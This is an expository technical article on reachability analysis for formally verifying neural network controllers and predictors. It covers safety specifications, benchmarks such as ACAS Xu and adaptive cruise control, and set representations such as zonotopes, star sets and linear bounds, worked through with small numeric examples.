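# Checking a safety specification against the computed reachable set of a learned controller or predictor

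## Learned controllers and predictors, and the set of states they can reach

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for proving that a mathematical model of a system never enters an unsafe state. The analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from a given range of starting states, then checks whether that set includes any unsafe states. Computer scientists first developed it to check programs and digital hardware, and in the 1990s they extended it to physical systems that change continuously. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks that control physical systems or predict what a system will do.

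Adaptive cruise control is a typical case. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a network with five layers of 20 neurons each sets the acceleration of a car that follows another. The front car starts at a position between 90 and 110 and the follower between 10 and 11, and their starting speeds also vary within small ranges. The front car then brakes suddenly. For the next 5 seconds, the gap must stay at or above a safe distance, which grows with the follower's speed. Those ranges contain infinitely many starting states, so test drives cannot cover them all.

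### The network and its two jobs

A feedforward neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers v, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants θ (the biases), and applies a fixed "activation" function to every entry of the result. The most common activation in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. A ReLU layer therefore computes

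y = max(0, Wv + θ),

and its output becomes the input of the next layer. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. "Feedforward" means that nothing flows backwards and the network keeps no memory, so the same input always gives the same output. Training fixes W and θ, and the analysis treats them as known constants.

Each ReLU neuron is either off (its output is zero) or on (its output is a linear expression of its input). Once we fix which neurons are on, the whole layer is linear up to a constant, and its output set is easy to compute. In *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018) compute the exact output set of a layer as a union of pieces, one for each on/off pattern. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns, which is about a million for 20 neurons. One of the other benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a simple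 car model, has a controller with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, for which the number of patterns has 151 digits. Most of those patterns never occur for any input in the set of interest, but the growth explains why exact answers take so much computation.

In its first use, the network is a controller. It reads the state, a list of numbers that describes the physical system at one instant (positions, speeds, angles), and returns an action such as a force or a turn rate. The physical system, written as equations, is called the plant. Because a computer needs time to evaluate the network, Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, model a sampled controller, which reads the state at times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, and holds each action constant until the next reading while the plant keeps moving. The interval between readings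 is the control period, which is 0.1 seconds in the cruise control benchmark. Robotics researchers often call a learned controller a policy, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) do in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

The network's second use is as a predictor. A single application maps an input to a forecast, for instance from a vehicle's present state to its position one second later. If each forecast is fed back in as the next input, the network forecasts a whole path. The network then mathematically replaces the plant's equations, and most of what follows still holds. However, the reachable states are then forecast states, so a proof about them applies only to the forecast.

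### Trajectories and the reachable set

The model, the starting set, the disturbance and the time horizon together define the behaviour under study. The starting set contains every state in which the system may begin. The disturbance is anything that affects the system but is outside the controller's control, such as wind or measurement error. The time horizon is the number of steps or seconds that the analysis covers. A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from one starting state and one course of disturbances.

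Disturbances are modeled as a set of allowed values, usually without probabilities. In the 500-neuron car benchmark, for example, the acceleration is subject to an error that can take any value between -0.0001 and 0.0001 at any moment. A proof must hold for every allowed course of disturbances, including the worst.

Because of the disturbance, a state has many possible successors. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write them as a set:

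next(x) = { x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε)·δ, for every ε in E }.

Here F is the plant's own motion, u is the network's action, E is the set of allowed disturbances and δ is the length of the time step. Applying next to a set means collecting the successors of all its members. The reachable set then follows by recursion. R(0) is the starting set, and

R(t+1) = next(R(t)).

R(t) is the set of states the system can be in after t steps. The union of R(0), R(1), … up to the horizon is the set of all states the system can reach in that time. In continuous time the definition is essentially the same, with a set for every instant instead of every step.

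In a toy example of the recursion, a cart has position x on a line with a wall at −1. The network has one ReLU neuron and returns the action u = −0.5·max(0, x), so it pushes the cart towards zero when x is positive and does nothing otherwise. The cart starts anywhere from 1 to 2, and at each step its position changes by u plus a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. For positive x the new position is 0.5x plus the disturbance, so the interval from 1 to 2 becomes 0.4 to 1.1. The next two reachable sets run from 0.1 to 0.65 and from −0.05 to 0.425.

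Such exact sets are rarely available for real systems. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, point out that for many types of system no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system can reach a given state. Limiting the question to a finite horizon helps in some cases. Practical methods therefore compute approximations that are guaranteed either to contain the true reachable set (over-approximations) or to lie inside it (under-approximations).

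For the cart, a crude over-approximation comes from bounding the position and the action separately and adding the two ranges. That ignores the fact that the strongest push goes with the largest x. It is valid, but it deteriorates quickly:

| Step | Exact reachable set | Crude over-approximation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.65 | −1.0 to 1.7 |
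| 3 | −0.05 to 0.425 | −1.95 to 1.8 |

The crude set touches the wall by step 2, although no trajectory of the cart comes near it by then. An easy way to get an under-approximation is to leave out the disturbance, which gives 0.5 to 1 after one step. The cart can reach every position in that range. Much of the research in this field aims to keep over-approximations tight with a tolerable amount of computation.

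If a computed set contains every state that the model can reach within the horizon, and this set does not intersect the unsafe set, then no trajectory of the model can enter the unsafe set within that horizon. Xiang and Johnson state this as a lemma with a one-line proof, since the reachable set lies inside the computed set and so cannot intersect the unsafe set either. The conclusion holds even if the computed set is much larger than the reachable set, as long as it includes every reachable state. Using such an over-approximation makes the method sound, meaning that it never reports "safe" for a model that can violate the requirement.

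Soundness also depends on the implementation. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) warn that rounding can make a reachable bad output look unreachable, so they build small tolerances into their equations.

Simulation, the usual way of testing such systems, examines one trajectory at a time. The tester picks a starting state and a course of disturbances, runs the model to the end, and looks at the result. Oded Maler's tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes reachability analysis as the same exploration in "breadth-first" order, advancing all runs together one step at a time. Each step takes far more computation than a step of an ordinary simulation.

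In the cart example, the lowest reachable position falls by 0.1 per step once it is below zero, because the network does nothing there. It is −0.95 after 12 steps and −1.05 after 13, so the cart is safe for 12 steps but can collide on the 13th. The recursion shows this directly, whereas a random simulation would almost never find the collision, because the disturbance has to push close to its maximum in the same direction at nearly every step.

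### The network alone and the network in its loop

A network can be checked alone or in a closed loop with the plant it controls. Checking it alone ("open-loop" verification) means finding which outputs it can give for a set of inputs. In the closed loop, the controller's action changes the plant's state, and the new state becomes the controller's next input.

Lomuscio and Maganti check a controller alone. Their network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons. It balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing left or right, and gives each push a score. They use a solver to look for a state where the pole leans 4 to 5 degrees to the right, the cart is near the middle and almost at rest, and the score for pushing right does not exceed the score for pushing left by 100. The solver finds none, so the network scores the correct push higher everywhere in that region. This does not show that the pole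 stays up, which depends on how the pole and cart respond and on where they are when the network next chooses a push.

The toy cart has the same gap. Its network pushes the cart back for every input where the cart is on the positive side, but the cart can still hit the wall. Conversely, a network may give a terrible output for some input that the plant never produces under that controller.

The best-known real example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. Its designers compressed a very large table of advisories into 45 small networks, which became a standard test case for network verification. Most of that work checks the networks alone, against properties such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn". Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, argue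 that such properties do not prove safety because they leave out how the aircraft responds to a turn, and because the system runs continuously and may change its advice a second later.

Bak and Tran then analysed the closed loop, working backwards from the collision states to find which starting states could lead to them. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight ahead. They counted an approach within 500 feet horizontally, with no vertical separation, as a collision, and usually found one within a minute of computing. In one case the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, as it should, but the aircraft is too slow to get away. In another, the aircraft is already leaving the intruder's path when the system turns it back in. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left turn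 to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder wraps around from −180 to 180 degrees. A property that covers only one decision at a time can easily miss this last fault, because it appears in the sequence of decisions.

### Where the method comes from

Computing the states a system can reach is an older idea than its use on neural networks. In the early 1980s computer scientists began to prove properties of digital hardware and software by model checking, which explores all the states a program can reach. In the 1990s they extended this to hybrid systems, where a discrete program interacts with a continuously changing environment, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems*, Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995) give the example of a water tank whose level rises by 1 inch per second with the pump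 on and falls by 2 inches per second with it off, while every switch takes effect 2 seconds late. They prove that a monitor which signals at 5 and 10 inches keeps the level between 1 and 12 inches. As in modern methods, their procedure computes sets of states step by step, as unions of regions with flat sides, and uses larger enclosing sets where the exact iteration would never end. According to Althoff and colleagues, the first tools for more complex continuous motion followed in the early 2000s.

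Early results for neural networks were few and scattered. Xiang and Johnson cite an earlier "abstraction-refinement" method, which computes a coarse approximation of a network's output set and sharpens it where necessary. In 2017 Lomuscio and Maganti turned the question of whether a ReLU network can produce a given output into an optimisation problem for a standard solver, and noted that an independent method using a logic-based solver had appeared earlier. In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017), Xiang, Tran and Johnson covered the input set with small boxes, ran the network once at the centre of each, and bounded how far the output could move within the box. This over-approximated the whole output set from finitely many runs, and they tried it on a model of a two-joint robotic arm.

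Both of those methods analyze the network alone. Xiang and several colleagues moved to the closed loop in 2018 by feeding the output set of a ReLU controller into a plant that switches between linear modes, and repeating this at each step. Xiang and Johnson then extended the approach to nonlinear plants and other activation functions by alternating between computing the network's output set and computing the plant's response to it. Such tools now compete every year. Closed-loop tools compete at ARCH-COMP, whose neural network category had its eighth round in 2026. VNN-COMP, which covers networks alone, held its seventh round that year (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

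## Stating a safety requirement as sets

To check a requirement such as "keep a safe distance" against a reachable set, an engineer first has to turn it into a region of states. In the cruise control benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues define the safe distance as 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. If x_lead and x_ego are the positions of the two cars and v_ego is the follower's speed, the requirement is

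x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_ego.

The states that violate this inequality form the unsafe set. Because the inequality is linear, the unsafe set is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Whether a state is safe depends on both position and speed. For example, a gap of 50 is safe at speed 28, where the required gap is 49.2, but unsafe at speed 29, where the required gap is 50.6.

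We can check the requirement at time zero by hand. The front car starts at 90 or more and the follower at 11 or less, so the distance is at least 79. The follower's speed is at most 30.2, so the required distance is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28. Every starting state therefore has a margin of at least 26.72. The rest of the proof repeats this comparison for every later moment up to the horizon.

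Comparing the range of distances with the range of required distances can fail to prove a requirement that holds. Suppose that at some later moment the distance lies between 50 and 60 and the required distance between 46 and 52. The ranges overlap, but the requirement can still hold if the ego car is slowest in the states where the distance is smallest. A more precise check is to find the minimum of x_lead − x_ego − 1.4·v_ego over the reachable set and test whether it is at least 10.

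The formula is also much stricter than the question Sasaki and colleagues describe, which is whether the cars collide. A gap of 50 at speed 30 already violates it. Proving the formula therefore rules out a collision, but the cars can violate it without colliding.

### A rule with a curved boundary

The same benchmark suite includes a spacecraft that approaches another one and must slow down as it gets closer. If (s_x, s_y) is its relative position and (v_x, v_y) its relative velocity, then for 40 seconds it must satisfy

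√(v_x² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054·√(s_x² + s_y²).

Here the safety margin is small from the start. The nearest starting position is (70, 70), about 99 from the target, where the speed limit is 0.403. The fastest starting velocity is 0.28 in each direction, a speed of 0.396.

Like the cruise control rule, this one ties speed to distance, but no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly. For a given position, the permitted velocities form a disc. One way around this is to prove a stricter linear rule instead. For example, we could require that v_x and v_y each stay, in absolute value, below

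(0.2 + 0.002054·(s_x + s_y)/√2)/√2.

Any state that obeys the stricter rule also obeys the original, because (s_x + s_y)/√2 is never larger than the distance. The starting set passes the stricter rule, with 0.28 against a limit of 0.285. However, a craft at (70, 70) moving along one axis at speed 0.3 breaks the stricter rule but obeys the original, so breaking the stricter rule doesn't show that the original is broken. This benchmark is still unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear rule.

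### Avoiding, staying inside and time windows

Both of these are "avoid" requirements. If A(t) is the unsafe set at time t and T is the horizon, the condition is

R(t) ∩ A(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to T.

The unsafe set may depend on time, for instance when an obstacle moves. It may also leave some state variables unconstrained. In a navigation benchmark, a robot must not enter the square where both of its position coordinates lie between 1 and 2, whatever its heading and speed.

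Sometimes it is easier to describe the good states. With a safe set S, the condition is

R(t) ⊆ S for every t from 0 to T,

which is the same as avoiding everything outside S. In the TORA benchmark, where a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring, all four state variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. A state is outside this box if any one variable is too high or too low, so the unsafe set is a union of eight half-spaces.

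The safe set can instead be a union of regions. In VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, the intruder must be more than 100 feet above or below the aircraft at each of the first ten steps. If part of the reachable set lies in the upper region and the rest in the lower, the system is safe, but a test of whether the whole set lies in one region would reject it.

Some requirements apply only for part of the time:

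R(t) ⊆ S for every t from a to b.

In the single pendulum benchmark, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. The angle starts between 1 and 1.175, so nearly all starting states are outside the safe range, and the requirement would be false if it applied from the start. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the requirement as an avoid requirement with time steps of 0.05 seconds. Their avoid set A(t) is empty before step 10 and contains all angles outside the safe range from step 10 to step 20.

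In continuous time, "every t" includes the moments between time steps. Sets computed only at isolated instants could miss a brief violation between them, so *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2025) computes an enclosure for each whole interval between two steps.

### Reaching a goal

A "reach" requirement says that every trajectory must enter a goal set G by time T. Without disturbances, each starting state x has a single trajectory, and the requirement is:

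for every x in R(0), there is a t ≤ T at which the trajectory from x is in G.

The order matters here. Since "for every x" comes first, each trajectory may arrive at its own time. The usual test on reachable sets reverses the order:

there is one time t* ≤ T such that R(t*) ⊆ G.

If the test succeeds, every trajectory is in G at t*, so the requirement holds. But the requirement can also hold when the test fails. For example, a cart might start anywhere from 0 to 2 and move exactly 1 to the right at every step, with a goal from 4 to 5.

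| Step | Reachable set | Starting positions now in the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 2 only |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 1 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 0 only |

Every trajectory visits the goal, because a step of length 1 cannot jump over it. But the reachable set always has length 2, which is too long to fit inside the goal. These sets are exact, so a tighter computation would not help. Splitting the starting set helps, because the carts that start between 0 and 1 are all in the goal at step 4, and those that start between 1 and 2 are all there at step 3.

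*Closing the Loop* defines the reach property under disturbances to mean that for every starting state there is a time at which all of its possible successors are in the goal set G. If two trajectories start from the same state in different winds, there must be a step at which both are in G. This is stronger than requiring each trajectory to reach G eventually, and splitting the starting set cannot remove this difference, because it exists even for a single starting state.

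*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) fixes the common time in advance and tests whether the reachable set is inside G at the last step. This matches the requirement for the navigation robot, which must be in its goal region at 6 seconds. It is too strict for a requirement to reach the goal by a deadline, since a trajectory that enters early and leaves again would fail. The difference hardly matters in the 500-neuron car benchmark, because simulations enter the goal only at the very end of the allowed 10 seconds.

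*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines a sequence of backward sets ending in the goal G. Each set contains the states whose successors are all certain to land in the next set. The paper's backward condition requires one such set to contain all starting states, so again every trajectory must be in the goal after the same number of steps. Its forward condition allows a different time for each starting state.

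If the system must also stay in the goal, the condition becomes:

there is a t* such that R(t) ⊆ G for every t from t* to T.

Requiring all trajectories to be in G at a common time t* is harmless if they must also stay there, because the whole set is in G once the last one has arrived. However, the specification needs a deadline for t*, because otherwise a system could satisfy it by arriving at the last moment and not staying at all. The quadrotor benchmark requires the drone to bring its altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and remain there, with a horizon of 5 seconds, but the text gives no deadline for arriving. *Closing the Loop* encodes only the arrival, so a drone that passes through this band on its way up would satisfy the encoded version. The CartPole benchmark is clearer because it gives a time window. After 8 seconds for settling, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular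 velocity must stay within 0.001 of zero until 10 seconds.

### Requirements on a network's outputs

When a network is checked alone, the regions are sets of outputs. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, describe the safe region S as a union of polyhedra. Each polyhedron is the set of outputs y that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Cy ≤ d. The network is safe if and only if its output set lies inside S. For a predictor that forecasts a car's sideways position in its lane, "the forecast stays within 1.5 metres of the centre" is the polyhedron defined by y ≤ 1.5 and y ≥ −1.5.

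A classifier gives each class a score, and requirements on it usually compare these scores. For example, "class k must always score highest" means that y_k > y_j for every other class j. The safe region is then a convex polyhedron, and the unsafe region is the union of the half-spaces y_j ≥ y_k, one for each other class j.

For the requirement "class k must never score highest", the unsafe region is instead the single polyhedron where y_k ≥ y_j for every j, and the safe region is the union of the half-spaces y_j > y_k. Looking for one rival that beats class k on every input would be too strict, because different inputs may have different winners. Requiring one common arrival time is too strict for the same reason.

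*Reluplex* (2017) includes requirements of this kind for the ACAS Xu networks, which score five advisories, with the lowest score marking the best. One property requires that, in certain situations, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, meaning that it is never the worst advice. Two other properties, for an intruder directly ahead, require that the network never advise "clear of conflict". Their unsafe region is the set of outputs where that advisory has the lowest score.

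### Temporal logic on sequences of sets

Engineers often need to combine such requirements, for instance "avoid the obstacle until you reach the charging station, then stay there for a minute". Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for this. Its basic statements are conditions on the state at one moment, such as x > 3. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators that refer to time:

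- always[a,b] φ: φ holds at every moment from a to b
- eventually[a,b] φ: φ holds at some moment from a to b
- φ until[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some moment from a to b, and φ holds from now until then

The pendulum requirement is always[0.5,1] (0 ≤ θ ≤ 1), where θ is the angle. The requirement that the state x reach a goal set G within T₁ seconds and then stay there for T₂ seconds is eventually[0,T₁] always[0,T₂] (x ∈ G). The inner interval, [0,T₂], is measured from the moment of arrival.

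An STL formula is either true or false for a single trajectory. A reachable set contains many trajectories, and some may satisfy a condition while others violate it, so Besset and colleagues use three values. The condition "x is in P" is true if the computed set lies inside P, false if the two do not overlap, and undetermined otherwise. When conditions are combined, "false and undetermined" is false, "true or undetermined" is true, and "true and undetermined" is undetermined. If the whole formula is undetermined, their method finds the sets that caused this and refines only those.

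The order of quantifiers also matters for "until", which Besset and colleagues count as true only if there is one moment at which ψ is true for the whole set. The same requirement applies to "eventually", a special case of "until". In the cart example above, every trajectory reaches the goal, but the set is never entirely inside the goal at any one step, so "eventually in the goal" is undetermined.

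*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) avoids this problem for linear systems. It starts from an existing method, reachset temporal logic, which converts an STL formula into many small checks joined by "and" and "or". Each check tests that the reachable set, at one time step or between two steps, does not intersect certain polyhedra. If the combined checks pass, all trajectories satisfy the formula. A system can satisfy its formula and still fail the checks, and the paper gives an example.

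Their remedy is to record which starting states and disturbances could fail each check. When checks are joined by "or", a starting state and disturbance count as a possible violation only if they could fail every alternative. For the cart, the check at step 3 fails for starting positions below 1, and the check at step 4 fails for those above 1. No starting position fails both, which proves the requirement without splitting the starting set in advance.

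According to *pacSTL* (2025), earlier set-based temporal logics either require the conditions inside such formulas to be linear or rely on interval approximations, which can be much too cautious. The docking rule is the kind of condition these logics handle poorly.

### What the specification has to fix

A checkable specification needs more than a region. In *Closing the Loop*, a complete problem has eleven parts, including the model, the starting set, the disturbances, the horizon, the time step, and the goal set and the unsafe set at each step. If a specification leaves any of these open, two people can check different claims under the same name.

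In the cruise control benchmark, the front car's braking command is fixed at −2, so a proof does not cover harder braking. The VerticalCAS requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose in response to an advisory. But Sasaki and colleagues let tools that cannot handle all choices assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. A proof under the first assumption does not cover a pilot who ever picks a different acceleration. The controller's timing can also change the result. The tool immrax treats the network as reacting continuously instead of once per control period, and with this timing it found a violation in the single pendulum benchmark, which other tools had verified.

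The standard formats for checking a network on its own are ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the specification, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A VNN-LIB file lists inequalities on inputs and outputs, and the solver looks for an input that satisfies them all. The file must therefore describe a violation of the requirement, and the writer has to work out that negation by hand, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. To prove that output 0 always scores above output 1, the writer includes "output 0 ≤ output 1" in the file, and the proof succeeds if the solver finds that no input satisfies all the inequalities.

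Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version of this format had no formal grammar, so solvers came to accept incompatible variants. It also had no way to specify whether the numbers were exact reals or the rounded numbers a computer uses. Their new version fixes both problems and allows several networks in one query.

Closed-loop benchmarks have no comparable standard. Sasaki and colleagues write that the specifications are still in a plain text file and the plants are supplied as ordinary program code, and they suggest a standard like VNN-LIB. This would help because published descriptions of a benchmark can disagree, as they do for TORA. Sasaki and colleagues multiply the output of both smaller controllers by 11 to get the action. *Closing the Loop* does the same for one of them, but multiplies the other's output by 22 and subtracts 11. If each group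 followed its own description literally, the two would be verifying different controllers.

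## Computing a set that contains every trajectory

Once the specification is fixed, a reachability tool can start computing the sets to compare with it. For a sampled controller, it works through one control period at a time. The cruise control benchmark takes 50 rounds of the same procedure:

1. Start with a set X that contains every state the system can be in when the controller takes its reading.
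2. Compute a set that contains every action the network can return for a state in X.
3. Move the states forward through the plant's equations for one period, holding each action constant and allowing every disturbance.
4. Use the set of states at the end of the period as the next X.

For the third step, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) treats the action as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero and divides the period into smaller time steps.

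*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows by induction that the procedure is sound. The first X is the starting set. If X contains every reachable state at one reading, and every calculation in the round errs only by making a set too large, then the next X contains every reachable state at the next reading. The induction does not bound how much too large the sets become, which depends mostly on how the tool stores them.

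A small example shows the differences. A state x starts between −1 and 1. The network has two ReLU neurons, and its action is

u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The plant then moves to x − 0.5u. If x is positive, the first neuron returns x and the second returns 0. If x is negative, the first returns 0 and the second returns −x. In both cases u = x, so the next state is 0.5x and the exact next set runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The safe set runs from −1.2 to 1.2, so the system is safe with a margin of 0.7 on each side. Nobody can simplify the formula by hand for a network with thousands of neurons, so a tool has to propagate sets through the layers.

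### Boxes

A box stores a lower and an upper bound for each variable. To find the smallest possible value of each output of an affine layer Wv + θ, we use the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. The opposite choice gives the largest value. To pass a box through a ReLU, we apply the ReLU to both bounds of each variable.

In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so both neurons output values between 0 and 1. Their difference u lies between −1 and 1. The next state x − 0.5u then lies between −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This interval is three times as wide as the exact set and extends beyond the safe set, so boxes fail to prove safety.

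The range for u is exact, so all the error comes from the last subtraction. A next state of 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = −1, but the network returns u = 1 when x = 1. As in the crude over-approximation of the toy cart, the boxes do not record which values of x and u occur together. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simpler example of this "dependency problem": if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1.

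### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of such connections by writing every variable in terms of shared factors. It is the set of all points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₘgₘ, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are called generators. An affine layer turns c into Wc + θ and each gᵢ into Wgᵢ, with no loss of precision. Adding an independent disturbance, itself a zonotope, means adding the centres and appending its generators to the list, as Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, show.

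A ReLU changes nothing if its input z is never negative, and returns zero if z is never positive. The hard case is a neuron that can be either on or off, which researchers call unstable. If z ranges from a < 0 to b > 0, the graph of the ReLU has a bend, which no affine expression can reproduce. The zonotope method encloses the graph in a band between two parallel lines, with slope λ = b/(b − a):

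λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz − λa.

The position within the band becomes a new factor, α_new. For a = −1 and b = 1, the slope is 0.5 and the neuron's output becomes 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25·α_new.

We can now follow the example through:

- The state is x = α₁.
- The first neuron returns 0.5α₁ + 0.25 + 0.25α₂.
- The second neuron returns −0.5α₁ + 0.25 + 0.25α₃.
- The action is the difference, u = α₁ + 0.25α₂ − 0.25α₃.
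- The next state is x − 0.5u = 0.5α₁ − 0.125α₂ + 0.125α₃.

The largest value of the last expression is 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.75, so the next set runs from −0.75 to 0.75. This set lies inside the safe set, which proves safety. The zonotope's range for u on its own is −1.5 to 1.5, which is wider than the box's. The zonotope still gives a tighter next set because α₁ appears in both x and u, and half of it cancels in the subtraction.

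### Star sets

A star set has the same form as a zonotope, but its factors satisfy a list of linear inequalities instead of each ranging freely from −1 to 1. An affine layer changes the centre and generators but not the inequalities. In Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, the exact method splits the star at every unstable neuron. The neuron outputs z unchanged in the part with the added inequality z ≥ 0, and it outputs zero in the part with z < 0. To avoid needless splits, the method first computes the range of each z by linear programming, a standard way to maximise a linear expression under linear inequalities.

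In the example, splitting the first neuron gives a star with α₁ ≥ 0 and one with α₁ < 0. The second neuron never changes sign within either part, so it needs no split. The next state is 0.5α₁ in both parts, and the union of the two resulting sets is the exact set from −0.5 to 0.5.

With more neurons and more steps, the number of stars can grow very quickly. A cheaper version keeps a single star and encloses the bend of each unstable ReLU in a triangle. The output y becomes a new factor with the inequalities

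y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a).

The triangle has half the area of the zonotope's band. Maximising and minimising x − 0.5u under these inequalities again gives −0.5 to 0.5 here, without any split. This matches the exact range partly by luck, because the triangles also allow extra points, such as a next state of 0.25 when x = 0, but these lie within that range.

The difference can be large on real networks. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) checked one property on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. They proved it for 2 networks using zonotopes and for 29 using relaxed stars. Using exact stars, they determined whether it held for all 45.

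Another exact representation, the hybrid zonotope, adds on/off variables to a zonotope so that one set can represent all the cases. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for controllers with memory. The hybrid zonotope's size grows in proportion to the total number of unstable neurons over all steps, and the method switches to triangles to keep the size below a chosen limit.

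### Linear bounds

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that CROWN methods start from the quantity we want to bound and work back to the input, rather than carrying a set forward through the layers. At each unstable ReLU, they replace the output with one of two lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, b(z − a)/(b − a), and the lower line is sz, where the slope s can take any value between 0 and 1. For an upper bound on the final quantity, they use the upper line for neurons with a positive coefficient and the lower line for neurons with a negative one. They substitute affine layers exactly.

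For the upper bound in the example, we begin with

x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

The first neuron has a negative coefficient, so we replace ReLU(x) by sx. The second has a positive one, so we replace ReLU(−x) by 0.5(−x) + 0.5. The sum simplifies to

(0.75 − 0.5s)·x + 0.25.

With s = 0.5, its maximum is 0.75, the same as for the zonotope, because both lines then have slope 0.5. With s = 1, its maximum is 0.5, which is exact. By symmetry, the lower bounds are −0.75 and −0.5, respectively.

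The best slope depends on what we want to bound. For u alone, s = 0 gives the exact range and s = 1 gives one twice as wide:

| Method | Range for u alone | Next set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes | −1 to 1 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Linear bounds, s = 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Zonotope, or linear bounds with s = 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Linear bounds, s = 1 | −2 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Relaxed or exact stars | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

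A tool that sought the tightest bounds on the action alone would choose s = 0 here and get a next set twice as wide as necessary. Many tools therefore adjust the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the bounds on the quantity that matters. They first need the range of every neuron's input z, which they can get by applying the same backward procedure to the part of the network before that neuron. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient in training, and graphics processors can run many passes in parallel.

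### Plants with curved dynamics

If the plant is linear, its equations are another affine layer, and zonotopes and stars pass through exactly. Most plants are nonlinear, so tools often use a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. For example, on the range from −0.5 to 0.5, sin x equals x − x³/6 up to an error of at most 0.0003. On the range from −2 to 2, the error bound grows to 0.27, so the model is less precise for wide sets.

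To follow a differential equation, Shen and Chou use a standard construction called Picard iteration. It inserts a guess for the path into the equation and integrates to get a better guess. The remaining error also needs a guaranteed bound. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1, and the polynomial is 1 − t for t from 0 to 0.1. We guess that the error is between −0.01 and 0.01 and integrate once more:

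1 − ∫(1 − s + error) ds = 1 − t + t²/2 − ∫ error ds,

where both integrals run from s = 0 to s = t. The new error is t²/2 minus the last integral, which lies between −0.001 and 0.006. Since this range fits inside our guess, the true path must stay within it. If it had not fitted, we would have had to try a larger guess.

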